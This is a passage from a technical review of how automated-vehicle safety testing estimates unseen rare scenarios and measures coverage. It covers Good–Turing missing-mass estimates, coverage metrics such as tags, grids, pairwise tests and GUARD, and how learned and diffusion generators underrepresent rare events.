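| Catalogue | Categories | p_new = 10⁻³ | p_new = 10⁻⁴ | p_new = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, motorway | 15 | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| Invented, motorway | 45 | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
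| Invented, city | 30 | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |
| Learned from highD | 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| Learned from highD | 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| Learned from highD | 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |
| Hypothetical type alone | – | 2,996 | 29,957 | 299,573 |

When the hypothetical type is much rarer than all the others, the number of samples needed depends mainly on how long that type takes to appear, and most entries are close to the bottom row. (The two figures near 333,000 are 11 per cent too high to fit this explanation, and Hauer and colleagues don't account for the difference.) If the catalogue already contains rarer types, the number depends mainly on them instead. The invented city catalogue has fifteen types with probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.0005, so it needs 46,007 samples even with p_new = 10⁻³.

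Roßberg and colleagues report that their results contradict the earlier finding that the number of categories makes no difference. The conflict is limited, because the earlier finding applied only where the hypothetical type was the rarest. Splitting the same recordings into more categories produces rarer categories. A category that contains one of the 9,841 training scenarios has a frequency of about 10⁻⁴ and alone requires about 29,500 samples, close to the figure for 128 categories. The training set would therefore pass the test at p_new = 10⁻³ with 64 categories and fail it with 128, although the recordings are identical.

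These numbers are rough. The rule for choosing the number of simulation runs required trillions, but the researchers stopped at 100,000. The frequencies also differ from those on a motorway, because they balanced the data to make lane-keeping, left lane changes and right lane changes about equally common. A more basic problem is that the network assigns every scenario to the nearest existing entry. It would put a car driving the wrong way in a familiar category, so the scenario would not be counted as new.

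### Counting requirements instead of scenarios

Engineers can list the requirements a system might violate instead of listing scenarios. *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (Chi, Turrini and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to parametric Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process describes a system that moves between states, partly by chance and partly through choices that the model leaves open. In a parametric one, the probabilities depend on unknown quantities, such as the share of messages a network loses. Each requirement fails for some values of these quantities. The tester draws values at random and checks every requirement for each draw, so one draw may expose several failures.

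If qⱼ is the probability of drawing a value that violates requirement j, and wⱼ is a weight for its importance, the expected weighted number of undiscovered violations after n tests is

w₁(1 − q₁)ⁿ + w₂(1 − q₂)ⁿ + … + w_M(1 − q_M)ⁿ,

where M is the number of requirements. With all weights equal to one, this is the same sum from which the coupon bound follows. It holds even if the regions overlap, because the expected value of a sum doesn't depend on how its parts are related.

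Chi and colleagues applied it to ten models of communication protocols and distributed algorithms, with two to five requirements each. They obtained values for the qⱼ by drawing 256 parameter settings, checking each exactly and calculating lower confidence limits. The lowest limit for each model was between about 0.25 and 0.30, so violations were easy to find, and 9 to 13 tests were enough to reduce the expected number of undiscovered violations to 0.1. In 64 repetitions of ten tests, the average number left undiscovered stayed below the certified limit for every model.

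The certificate becomes much harder to obtain when failures are rare. Reaching the same target for a violation with a probability of 10⁻⁶ would take 2.3 million tests, and 256 preliminary draws would almost certainly miss it. The lower limit on its probability would then be zero, and no number of tests would satisfy the formula. Sampling gives a positive limit only if at least one draw produces the violation, which means it has already been discovered. A list of requirements is also coarse. Once an automated vehicle has collided after a cut-in, the requirement to avoid collisions counts as violated, and the formula doesn't account for collisions with other causes.

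### The Good–Turing estimate

The missing mass is the total probability of all categories that have not appeared in a sample. Good and Alan Turing found a way to estimate it while working on the Enigma cipher during the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. If f₁ is the number of categories that have appeared exactly once, the estimate is

missing mass ≈ f₁ / n.

Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, interpret the estimate f₁/n by leaving each of the n scenarios out of the sample in turn. The category of the left-out scenario is new to the others only if it occurred once in the whole sample. This is true of f₁ scenarios, so f₁/n is the share of scenarios that would have been new if they had come last. On average, the estimate exactly equals the missing mass of a sample of n − 1 scenarios.

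Suppose a developer generates 100,000 scenarios and finds 40 categories that appear exactly once. The estimated probability that the next scenario belongs to a new category is 40/100,000, or about one in 2,500. The calculation doesn't require knowing how many categories exist or how probable the rarest one is.

The error in the missing-mass estimate can be larger than the estimate itself. The worst typical error over all possible distributions is of the order of 1/√n, which is about 3 × 10⁻³ for 100,000 samples. In *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017) put it more exactly at 0.78/√n, or 2.5 × 10⁻³. That is about six times the estimate in the example, so this guarantee cannot distinguish a missing mass of 4 × 10⁻⁴ from one of zero. They also quote an older bound that holds for every distribution, but at 95 per cent confidence and 100,000 samples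 it allows an error of 0.29, which is too large to be useful.

The sample itself suggests a smaller error than the worst case. A distribution close to the worst case has about 117,000 equally likely categories, and some 43,000 of them would appear exactly once in 100,000 samples, compared with only 40 here. Rajaraman and colleagues derive a formula for the error based on the numbers of categories seen once and twice. If 20 categories had appeared twice, the formula would give a typical error of about 9 × 10⁻⁵, less than a quarter of the estimate. This is an approximation that uses observed counts in place of expected ones, so it does not provide a guarantee for every distribution.

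### Why the estimate fails for the rarest categories

For safety, the relative error in the missing-mass estimate matters more than the absolute error. An error of 10⁻⁵ is harmless if the missing mass is 10⁻² and serious if it is 10⁻⁷. For example, a generator might have one category with a probability of 10⁻⁶ while all its others are common. After 100,000 samples, there is a 90 per cent chance that the rare category hasn't appeared, in which case the missing mass is 10⁻⁶ and the estimate is zero. If the category has appeared once, the missing mass is zero and the estimate is 10⁻⁵. The estimate is almost exactly right on average but wrong in both cases.

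Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no estimator of the missing mass can achieve a small relative error for every distribution, however large the sample. Their proof uses categories whose probabilities halve at each step, with each step split into two parts in the ratio 1 to 3 or 3 to 1. A sample may contain one part of a pair and miss the other, and the same sample can arise under either split. The missing masses under the two splits are in the ratio 5 to 7, but an estimator that uses only the sample must give the same answer for both.

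The theorem guarantees only that the relative error exceeds 0.01 per cent with a probability above 0.01 per cent, and the authors made no serious effort to improve these constants. It therefore rules out a universal guarantee but does not show that errors are usually large. A parallel theorem covers continuous quantities. For example, no method can guarantee a small relative error for every distribution when estimating the probability that the next scenario will contain harder braking than any before it.

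Good–Turing does work for some heavy-tailed distributions. In *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2017) showed that with heavy tails the ratio of the estimate to the true missing mass approaches one. Such distributions have so many rare categories that the number seen exactly once keeps rising as the sample grows, and the estimate relies on these categories. A developer can track this number as samples accumulate. If it falls to a handful, the estimate rests on very little data. Even a steady rise up to 100,000 samples doesn't prove that the rise will continue.

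Another solution is to assume a formula for the whole distribution. Mossel and Ohannessian show that if the probabilities are known to shrink by a constant factor from one category to the next, we can estimate that factor from the common categories and use it to estimate the missing mass. This estimate assumes that the formula also holds for the unseen categories.

### The generator's unseen mass and the road's

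The Good–Turing calculation applies only to the distribution that produced the sample. For generated scenarios, it estimates q, the probability that the generator's next scenario belongs to a category it has not yet produced. It does not estimate p, the probability that a scenario on the road belongs to a category missing from the generated set, which can be completely different from q.

Suppose a generator has lost some of the variety in its training data and produces only 200 categories, each with a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. After a million samples, every category has appeared about a hundred times or more. Because none has appeared just once, the estimated missing mass is zero, yet the lost categories might account for one in a thousand encounters on the road. A better generator that occasionally produced those categories would have some that appeared only once, so its estimated missing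 mass would be higher and, by that measure alone, it would look less complete.

*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI systems that search for new knowledge by generating candidates, checking them and training on the ones that pass. It shows that Good–Turing measures how much a batch repeats itself under the current generator, not how much valid material remains undiscovered.

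Only road data can show which scenarios occur on the road. Good–Turing, applied to recorded scenarios, estimates the p of categories missing from the recordings. A simpler way to estimate what the generated set misses is to take new road recordings and count the scenarios whose categories the generated set lacks. If 12 of 100,000 recorded scenarios belong to such categories, the estimated share is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. If none do, the true share is below 3 × 10⁻⁵ with 95 per cent confidence, by the same rule that gives 3/q. The new recordings must not have been used to train the generator or define the categories, because a generator can reproduce its training data and still miss much else.

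The recorded scenarios also have to be independent. Ben-Hamou and colleagues note that this assumption may be unrealistic even in standard applications such as counting words, where each word depends on the ones before it. The same problem arises in driving. If a car passes one unusual set of roadworks and records 30 merges of the same odd kind there, that category has 30 appearances, so Good–Turing doesn't count it as rare. Yet the fleet met it on only one trip, and there may be many other kinds of roadworks it hasn't met. It would be safer to count the categories that appear on only one trip and divide by the number of trips, though this leaves far fewer samples.

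### Seen once, or seen often enough

Missing mass treats a category as covered after a single appearance, but one example is rarely enough to train a model or judge a vehicle. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) therefore extends the idea to the total probability of all categories that have appeared fewer than a chosen number of times. With a threshold of one, the blind-spot mass is the missing mass. Higher thresholds require much more data. At 95 per cent confidence, seeing a rare category at least five times takes about three times as many samples as seeing it at least once.

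Pal and colleagues tested the measure outside driving, on data from wearable motion sensors, sorted by activity, sensor tilt and intensity of movement, and on records of 275 hospital admissions, sorted by diagnosis code. With a threshold of five, the blind-spot mass was about 95 per cent in both datasets. They interpret this agreement as a sign that poor coverage is a general property of machine learning in use. The agreement is weak evidence for that claim, because 275 admissions spread over many diagnosis codes will leave most codes with fewer than five cases in any hospital.

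The paper's reported results use observed frequencies as the probabilities, although it presents the measure as a Good–Turing method. A category that never appeared therefore has a probability of zero and adds nothing to the total. The published figures measure how thinly the data cover the categories already seen. To include unseen categories, a developer would have to add the Good–Turing term.

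### How the choice of categories changes the answer

Pal and colleagues also divided one set of sensor data into 14, then 44, then 78 states, and the blind-spot mass rose with each finer division. The effect can be far larger. Take 100,000 real cut-ins from the earlier example, where 95 per cent are spread evenly over the common corner of the rectangle, and suppose the other 5 per cent are spread evenly over the rest.

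On the grid of 200 cells, each 10 metres by 1 metre per second, even the rarer cells contain about 30 cut-ins on average. No cell is likely to contain exactly one, and the estimated missing mass is zero. With cells of one centimetre by one centimetre per second, the rectangle has 20 million cells, nearly 98,000 of the cut-ins are alone in theirs, and the estimated missing mass is 98 per cent. Both estimates are accurate for their own categories. The coupon bound for seeing every cell with 95 per cent confidence also rises, from about 27,000 samples on the coarse grid to 6.3 billion on the fine one.

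A reasonable aim is to make categories fine enough that a vehicle which passes one test in a category would pass the others too. One-centimetre cells are finer than necessary for most purposes, since a vehicle will nearly always respond the same way to gaps of 30.00 and 30.01 metres. The 200 cells are too coarse near the boundary of F, because it runs through some of them. Roßberg and colleagues looked for a measure for choosing the right number of categories but didn't find one. The scenarios within each category were more alike in larger catalogues, but those catalogues were no better at predicting whether a car would change lanes next.

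The right way to divide scenarios into categories also depends on the vehicle. Hauer and colleagues give the example of a lane change into a gap between two cars. One version of an ADS moves into the gap and comes too close to the car in front. Another keeps a larger safety distance and stays in its lane, so the same test no longer contains a lane change. Categories that separate passes from failures for one software version may therefore not separate them for the next.

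## How is coverage measured, and what does 100 per cent mean?

Every coverage metric is a fraction that divides what a set of tests has reached by everything in a list or parameter space that someone has defined. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) adopts two requirements from earlier work on testing robots: a metric must give a percentage, and 100 per cent must be achievable in practice. Kilometres driven fail the first requirement because they have no upper limit, and the number of failures found fails it because nobody knows the total. A metric that meets both requirements needs a finite denominator, and the meaning of 100 per cent depends on how that denominator was chosen.

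### Categories and tags

The simplest metric is the share of listed categories that contain at least one test. De Gelder and colleagues refine it with tags, which are labels for details such as "truck" or "vehicle alongside in the left lane". If N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C that carry tag L, and the developer wants at least m examples of every combination, then

tag coverage = [sum of min(m, N(L, C)) over all combinations] / (m × number of tags × number of categories).

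With m = 10, a combination that occurs four times adds 4 to the sum, and one that occurs 4,000 times adds only 10. A surplus of ordinary car-following therefore can't make up for a shortage of other combinations.

The metric was tested on highD, a set of German motorway recordings. Each of 109,986 vehicles was treated in turn as the vehicle under test, which gave more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, labelled with 18 tags. Coverage was 100 per cent when each combination of category and tag had to occur at least ten times (m = 10). The rarest of the 180 combinations, a lane change with a vehicle behind during which a nearby vehicle moves right, occurred 12 times in the published counts, so the score falls once m exceeds 12. At m = 100 it is about 97 per cent, with nine combinations falling short. Eight of these belong to the two categories with the fewest scenarios, both of them lane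 changes by the vehicle under test.

Three further metrics measure how fully the categories account for what is in the recordings. *Time coverage* is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario. It came to about 75 per cent, and adding a single category, "no vehicle ahead", would raise it to 100. *Actor coverage* is the share of relevant road users who play a main part in at least one scenario. It reached 100 per cent only for vehicles in the same lane and no more than 10 metres ahead, and dropped when the researchers included neighbouring lanes or vehicles behind. The last metric also reflects how much of the time each nearby road user is part of a scenario.

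De Gelder and colleagues point out that such scores can easily mislead. Two categories, "driving on a motorway" and "driving on any other road", would give a time coverage of 100 per cent while describing almost nothing about the traffic. Software that detects scenarios where there are none also raises the score. More specific categories describe the traffic better, but some will contain few scenarios, which lowers the tag coverage.

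De Gelder and colleagues leave completeness to future research, since none of the four metrics detects what is missing from the recordings. If a drone failed to record a motorcyclist, all four could still reach 100 per cent. They also do not say what score would be high enough. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, reported no established method for deciding when coverage is sufficient.

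Some coverage scores rate the generation method instead of the tests it produces. The ODD Coverage Score in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* is a method's average rating on six aspects, including road types, pedestrians and cyclists, and regional traffic rules, multiplied by 100. Each aspect is rated from 0.1 to 1, so a method could score 100 before anyone had used it to produce a test.

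### Combinations of features

Tag coverage measures each tag separately. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) counts whole combinations of features, such as a left turn at a T-junction with oncoming traffic in light rain. Each combination is a class, so ten independent yes-or-no features would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 classes. Arranging the features in a tree removes some impossible classes, such as those with a lane change on a road with one lane. The metric is the number of observed classes divided by the number the tree allows.

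They applied it to 113,767 segments of simulated driving, totalling 1,104 hours. When the tree included only features of the road and of how the vehicle drove on it, coverage reached 100 per cent after 12,233 segments. Adding the behaviour of other road users reduced coverage to 48 per cent, and the full tree, which also included weather and time of day, reduced it to 26 per cent. In the full tree, 3,702 classes never appeared. Some of these may be impossible, because the tree gives only an upper limit on what can occur, so even unlimited driving might never bring coverage to 100 per cent. Others are rare in this simulator, where overtaking occurred in 0.25 per cent of the segments on multi-lane roads.

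### Parameter volume and grids

For continuous parameters, Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, measure the share of the parameter volume that tests have verified as safe. A single test is a point and has no volume, so they let it stand for a box around it. If wᵢ is the tolerance on either side in parameter i, and there are d parameters, the box has volume

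V₀ = 2w₁ × 2w₂ × … × 2w_d,

and covering a space of volume V takes V/V₀ evenly spaced tests, rounded up. For the cut-in, tolerances of 5 metres and 0.5 metres per second give the familiar grid of 200 cells. Only passed tests count, so a vehicle that fails in some boxes stays below 100 per cent until engineers improve it or show that no vehicle could avoid a collision there.

A box can count as verified even though the boundary of F runs through it. For example, in the box with gaps of 10 to 20 metres and closing speeds of 6 to 7 metres per second, the vehicle passes at the centre but fails in 30 per cent of the area, where the time to collision is under two seconds.

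The number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With ten bins per parameter, two parameters make 100 cells, five make 100,000 and ten make 10¹⁰. At ten seconds a test, a thousand machines would take more than three years to run one test in each of the 10¹⁰ cells. Halving the width of every bin would multiply that time by 1,024.

Glasmacher, Schuldes and colleagues (2023), in *Acquire Driving Scenarios Efficiently*, draw an ellipsoid around each scenario and measure the volume that the ellipsoids cover together, so the result doesn't depend on where the grid lines fall. This volume grows more and more slowly as they add scenarios, so they fit a curve to estimate the level at which it would stop growing, and measure coverage as a percentage of that level rather than of the whole parameter space. Coverage was 81.52 per cent for 13,599 scenarios from a set of drone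 recordings, described by each road user's speed on entering and leaving. A score of 100 per cent would mean that more scenarios from the same source would add no volume, even if most of the parameter space were empty. For a larger dataset that included some recording errors, the curve did not level off, because the errors kept adding new volume.

If every parameter is a yes-or-no condition, the grid is small enough to list in full. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle*, Proma, Vázquez and colleagues (2025) describe a warehouse vehicle's surroundings with four such conditions, which make 16 situations: whether the vehicle is passing a door, and whether an obstacle, a person or another vehicle is present. They then remove any situation that never occurred in testing. This guarantees full coverage of the remaining grid, but they acknowledge that the removed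 situations may include rare ones that are critical to safety.

### Combinations of t parameters

Testing by *t-way* combinations needs fewer tests than the full grid. A test set has full t-way coverage if, for every choice of t parameters, each combination of their values appears in at least one test. Ten parameters of ten values each form 45 pairs, with 100 combinations of values per pair, or 4,500 in total. Each test covers 45 of these, so covering all pairs takes at least 100 tests. Covering all triples takes at least 1,000, and the full grid takes 10¹⁰.

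Testing only t-way combinations is justified if no failure needs more than t conditions at the same time. Suppose a vehicle fails only when the road is wet, the sun is low and the car cutting in tows a trailer. Four tests cover all pairs: one with none of these conditions, and one for each way of having exactly two. Pairwise coverage is then 100 per cent, but the tests miss the failure because none of them has all three conditions.

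### The same tests, a lower score

Suppose a developer runs 200 cut-ins on a dry road, one in each cell of the grid. The table shows how the score for these tests changes with the metric.

| Change to the metric | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 / 200 | 100% |
| Cells half as wide in both parameters | 200 / 800 | 25% |
| Largest gap raised from 100 to 150 metres | 200 / 300 | 67% |
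| Tags for dry and wet road added | 200 / 400 | 50% |
| The same tags, but counting only pairs of values | 230 / 260 | 88% |
| Five tests required in each cell | 200 / 1,000 | 20% |

Narrowing the range can also raise the score. A developer who had tested only closing speeds up to 10 metres per second would have 50 per cent coverage, and could make it 100 per cent by lowering the upper bound to 10. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025), safety standards require well-defined coverage of the operating conditions but leave bin boundaries to field-specific standards or, where none exist, to expert judgement.

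### Predicting the results between tests

Tu, Suo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, avoid bins by predicting the results of tests that nobody has run. In their framework, GUARD, each simulated test returns a number, such as the smallest distance between the vehicle and any other, and the vehicle passes if this is at least a threshold γ. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical model in which nearby points tend to have similar values, then predicts the number at every untested point. The prediction consists of a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small close to earlier tests and large far from them. From these,

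probability of a pass = Φ((μ − γ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. GUARD marks a point as passing if this probability is at least α, as failing if the probability of a failure is at least α, and otherwise as unknown. Coverage is the share of the space that is not unknown. For example, if γ is 1 metre, μ is 1.5 and σ is 0.5, the probability of a pass is 84 per cent. The point counts as covered with α = 0.7 but not with α = 0.95.

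GUARD chooses each new test to make βσ − |μ − γ| as large as possible, where β is a fixed weight. This favours tests whose predicted result is uncertain or close to the boundary between passing and failing. Tests far from the boundary would improve the prediction without changing the pass or fail verdict.

Tu and colleagues tested a motion planner in ten scenarios with five parameters each, including cut-ins and motorway merges. They gave each method 1,000 tests per scenario, set α to 0.7, and judged the results against a much finer grid of simulations.

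| Method | Coverage | Share of failing region correctly marked | Share of "passing" region that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, four bins per parameter | 87.7% | 25.0% | 18.9% |
| Pairs of parameters | 92.2% | 24.3% | 18.2% |
| Triples of parameters | 92.4% | 22.5% | 20.9% |
| GUARD | 94.3% | 58.9% | 5.9% |

GUARD did much better than the others, but even with 94.3 per cent coverage it marked 41 per cent of the failing region as passing or left it unknown. High coverage doesn't mean the vehicle is safe either. When Tu and colleagues compared the planner with a more aggressive version, the passing region shrank from 69.8 to 66.9 per cent of the space and the failing region grew from 18.5 to 24.0 per cent. Coverage is the sum of the two, so it rose from 88.3 to 90.9 per cent even though the aggressive planner was more dangerous.

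GUARD's probabilities are correct only if the Gaussian process describes the vehicle well. The results must vary smoothly enough with the parameters, so a software fault that causes a crash only within a narrow range of gaps could go unnoticed between two passed tests. The experiment may overstate GUARD's performance in this respect, because Tu and colleagues used linear interpolation to fill in values between the points of their fine grid, which removes any failure narrower than the grid spacing. They also acknowledge that GUARD uses a single measure of safety, that they did not consider discrete parameters such as vehicle type, and that the results depend on the simulator's realism. The grid and pairwise methods did well with one or two parameters and fell behind as the number rose to five, the most that Tu and colleagues tried.

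### Deciding what a run contains

All these metrics require each scenario to be assigned to a category or cell, which is expensive to do by hand for thousands of hours of driving. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) automates this for real recordings with a small neural network. The network takes internal features that the vehicle's perception software has already computed and predicts whether each of 68 kinds of conflict is present, such as another car turning across the vehicle's path. The kinds come from a large American study of human driving.

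The researchers had 90,000 scenes of 5 to 15 seconds from a fleet of automated vehicles. A largely automated tool designed by experts labelled 10,000 of them, and the researchers used 8,000 of those to train a large vision-language model. This model then labelled the other 80,000 scenes, and SCOUT learned to reproduce its labels. On the 2,000 scenes held back, the large model had an average F1 score (which penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms) of 0.84, and SCOUT had 0.80. SCOUT took 7.3 seconds per scene, the large model 69.4 seconds and a human annotator 10 to 15 minutes.

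This accuracy is good for finding which conflicts are common, but coverage depends on the rare ones. Suppose a conflict never occurs in the 90,000 scenes, but the network wrongly reports it in one scene in 10,000. The network would produce about nine false examples, and a metric that requires only one example would count the conflict as covered. SCOUT also inherits errors from the model used to train it, as Yildiz and colleagues acknowledge. And if the perception software misses a cyclist, the features may contain no information about the conflict.

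With world models, a developer knows what scenario was requested but not whether the model produced it. A prompt for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night may result in a daytime scene with only cars. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, therefore separate the conditions a tester requested from those that occurred (*realized* conditions) and those that occurred in a valid run. A valid run is plausible, does not repeat an earlier one and is free of faults in the simulation itself, such as a car stopping because the map has a gap. The final score is

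valid coverage = requested conditions that occurred in a valid run / requested conditions.

Researchers requested 360 runs from DriveArena, a simulator that generates camera images, using two driving systems, two durations and six descriptions of weather and traffic, with 15 runs of each combination. Only 304 runs were fully realized. The results ranged from 90 out of 90 for five-second runs with one driving system to 58 out of 90 for longer runs with the other. In one combination the driving system never responded, so those runs provide no evidence about its safety.

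A second study classified 690 of 1,219 dangerous-looking events from a traffic simulator as artefacts. Selecting 100 events for coverage alone produced 58 artefacts or invalid cases and 17 valid failures. The study's own rule, which also rewards risk and realism and penalises artefacts, selected 99 valid failures and no artefacts, with slightly lower coverage (0.229 instead of 0.243). The absence of artefacts is partly due to the study's design, since the rule and the evaluation penalise the same kind of event. The labels are also uncertain. In a check of 141 events, they agreed in only 41 per cent of cases, mostly because of disagreements over which failures were duplicates, although the check confirmed the artefact labels.

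### Does higher coverage find more faults?

In theory, spreading tests evenly over categories can be better at finding failures than sampling categories as often as they occur on the road, but this depends on how finely the categories are divided. Suppose the vehicle fails in only one of K categories, which accounts for a fraction p of encounters. Out of n tests, even spreading puts n/K in that category, while road-like sampling puts about n × p there. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) compares the two strategies on the assumption that, within the category, both are equally likely to hit a failure. Even spreading is then better if p is below 1/K. If the category makes up a thousandth of encounters, even spreading gives it five times as many tests as road-like sampling when there are 200 categories, but only a fifth as many when there are 5,000.

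Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, directly tested the link between coverage and faults. A simulated car met another at a T-junction in one of 12 configurations, with eight features of the weather and road surface divided into six bins each. The full grid has about 20 million cells, so they balanced each feature separately, giving values that had appeared less often a higher chance of being chosen next. They then planted three faults in the car's vision system, one at a time. The first made it ignore any detection with less than 95 per cent confidence, the second made it ignore vehicles away from the centre of the image, and the third made it brake only when another car was extremely close.

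| Crashes in 100 runs | No planted fault | Confidence | Centring | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage-guided tests | 30 | 58 | 51 | 37 |
| Random tests | 30 | 69 | 54 | 40 |

If we subtract the 30 crashes that happened without a planted fault, coverage-guided testing triggered the faults 28, 21 and 7 times, and random testing triggered them 39, 24 and 10 times. Tahir and Alexander call the two methods "more or less the same" at revealing faults, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance. They think the benefit of coverage is more reliable failure rates for each configuration, because random testing tried some configurations very few times. But even when spread evenly, 100 runs provide only about eight per configuration. The faults were also easy to trigger, so the experiment can't show which method would be better at finding a fault that needs one rare combination.

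Other comparisons don't show a consistent link between coverage and failures either. In Cui and colleagues' traffic-simulator study, selecting for coverage alone found 17 valid failures, and random selection found 15. In Tu and colleagues' experiment, testing triples of parameters gave higher coverage than the grid but identified less of the failing region. Tu and colleagues also varied the formula GUARD uses to judge how similar two tests are. One change raised GUARD's coverage from 87.3 to 90.4 per cent but reduced the share of the failing region it identified from 36.8 to 23.6 per cent.

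## How well do learned generators reproduce rare events?

A generator that gives a rare event a positive probability can still make it a thousand times rarer or more common than it is on the road. Three things can cause this error. The recordings may contain too few examples of the event. Common driving may dominate the training objective so heavily that errors on the event barely affect it. Or the model may be unable to represent the tails of the true distribution, in which case more recordings won't help.

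### Too few examples

Phoolari and colleagues trained their traffic generator on 200,000 scenarios. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁶ per scenario would appear 0.2 times in that set on average, with an 82 per cent chance of not appearing at all. If it is absent, the probability the generator gives it depends on how the network extrapolates from other scenarios. A set of ten million scenarios would contain about ten examples, and chance alone would still shift the event's observed frequency by about a third in either direction.

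*Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes standard traffic models as biased towards normal behaviour because they train mostly on it. Its own generator therefore trains on simulated dangerous scenes as well as the scarce real ones. This gives the generator more dangerous examples to learn from, but the developers choose how many simulated scenes to add, so those scenes can't be used to estimate how often such events happen on the road.

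*Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Merger and Goldt, 2026) presents a theory of what a diffusion model does with a few isolated examples. The theory starts from an idealised model with unlimited capacity, which in effect places a small bump of probability around each training example. Where there are many examples, the bumps overlap and the model can generate new scenarios between them, but where there are few, it can only return near-copies of single examples.

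In tests on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, Merger and Goldt found that the same model produced both copies of training images and new images. As the training set grew, copying disappeared first for images that resembled many others in the set and last for isolated ones. If traffic generators behave the same way, one whose training data includes only a single wrong-way driver might repeat that drive with small changes and never put a wrong-way driver on another kind of road.

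### An objective dominated by common cases

The *total variation distance* between the road and the generator is the largest difference between p(A) and q(A) for any set of scenarios A:

TV(p, q) = max over all A of |p(A) − q(A)|.

The total variation distance between the real and generated distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A distance of 0.01 means that no event's probability is wrong by more than one percentage point, but that still allows large relative errors for rare events. If an event's real probability is 10⁻⁶, the generator could give it any probability from 0 to about 0.01, so the event might never appear or might appear 10,000 times too often.

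Other measures of distance compare probabilities by their ratio. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over scenarios from the road. The *chi-squared divergence* is the average of (p(x)/q(x) − 1)² over scenarios from the generator. The strictest option requires p(x)/q(x) to stay within fixed limits for every scenario. The table shows what each would guarantee for an event with p = 10⁻⁶.

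| Guarantee | Smallest possible q | Largest possible q |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation at most 0.01 | 0 | about 0.01 |
| Kullback–Leibler at most 0.01 | about 10⁻⁴³⁴⁹ | about 0.01 |
| Chi-squared at most 0.01 | about 10⁻¹⁰ | about 0.01 |
| Ratio always between ½ and 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

A finite Kullback–Leibler divergence rules out q = 0 wherever p is positive, but q can still be effectively zero. The divergence is an average over road scenarios, so an error in the probability of a one-in-a-million event has a weight of only one in a million. To guarantee that q is at least half of p for this event, the divergence would have to be below about 1.9 × 10⁻⁷. Chi-squared penalises missing events more heavily, but it still allows the event to be 10,000 times too rare. Only the limit on the ratio gives the same relative accuracy for every event.

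These figures also show why training gives little weight to rare events. Hickling and Prangle (2024) point out in *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* that making the recordings as probable as possible amounts to minimising an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If an otherwise perfect generator gives the event a thousandth of its true probability, the divergence rises by only 6 × 10⁻⁶. A tiny improvement in how a model handles ordinary car-following would more than offset that increase.

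The stronger guarantees are hard to certify from data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on the average of log p(x), which is unknown. Testers can therefore use recordings to tell which of two generators fits better, but not how far the better one is from real traffic. The comparison is also too imprecise for rare events. If log q(x) typically varies by about 1 between scenarios, its average over 100,000 recordings has an error of about 0.003, which is about 16,000 times the 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ needed here.

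A limit on the ratio is harder still to confirm. Suppose a generator gives an event a probability of q = 10⁻⁹, and the true probability is 10⁻⁹ in one city and 10⁻⁶ in another. The generator is exactly right in the first city and too low by a factor of 1,000 in the second. There is a 90 per cent chance that 100,000 recordings from the second city would not include the event, and they would then look just like recordings from the first.

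Developers often compare a few histograms of generated and real traffic, such as those of speeds and gaps. The total variation distance between two histograms is only a lower bound on the distance between the full distributions, so a close match doesn't show that the generated traffic resembles real traffic in other respects.

### Rare training examples in diffusion models

Two recent studies looked at what diffusion models do with rare examples that are in the training data. Neither used driving data.

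Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, trained diffusion models on strings from an artificial grammar, in which rules repeatedly replace a symbol with two smaller ones. At one level of the grammar, some rules were more common than others. The training set contained 20,000 distinct strings out of about 6.4 billion possible ones. At first, the models' rule frequencies approached the true ones. Later, as the models began to copy training strings, they overused the most common rule and underused the rarer ones. They first copied strings made of common parts.

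The researchers then trained a model on 10,000 photographs of celebrities, labelled with attributes such as baldness. It also produced too many common features for a time before it began to copy the photographs. In the grammar experiments, stopping when the error on held-out data began to rise generally avoided the bias, although the bias could begin close to that point. The rare cases were also not very rare. In one set of experiments, with four rules and the steepest reported fall in frequency from one rule to the next, the rarest rule still accounted for about 4 per cent of choices.

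López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, found that a model can store a rare image without generating it. They added unusual images, including coloured handwritten digits, to 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, with between 1 and 32 copies of each. They drew 100,000 samples from each of two models and looked for near-copies of the added images. Those with fewer than about eight copies in the training set never appeared, though a model that reproduced training images in proportion to their frequency would have generated an image with four copies about 35 times.

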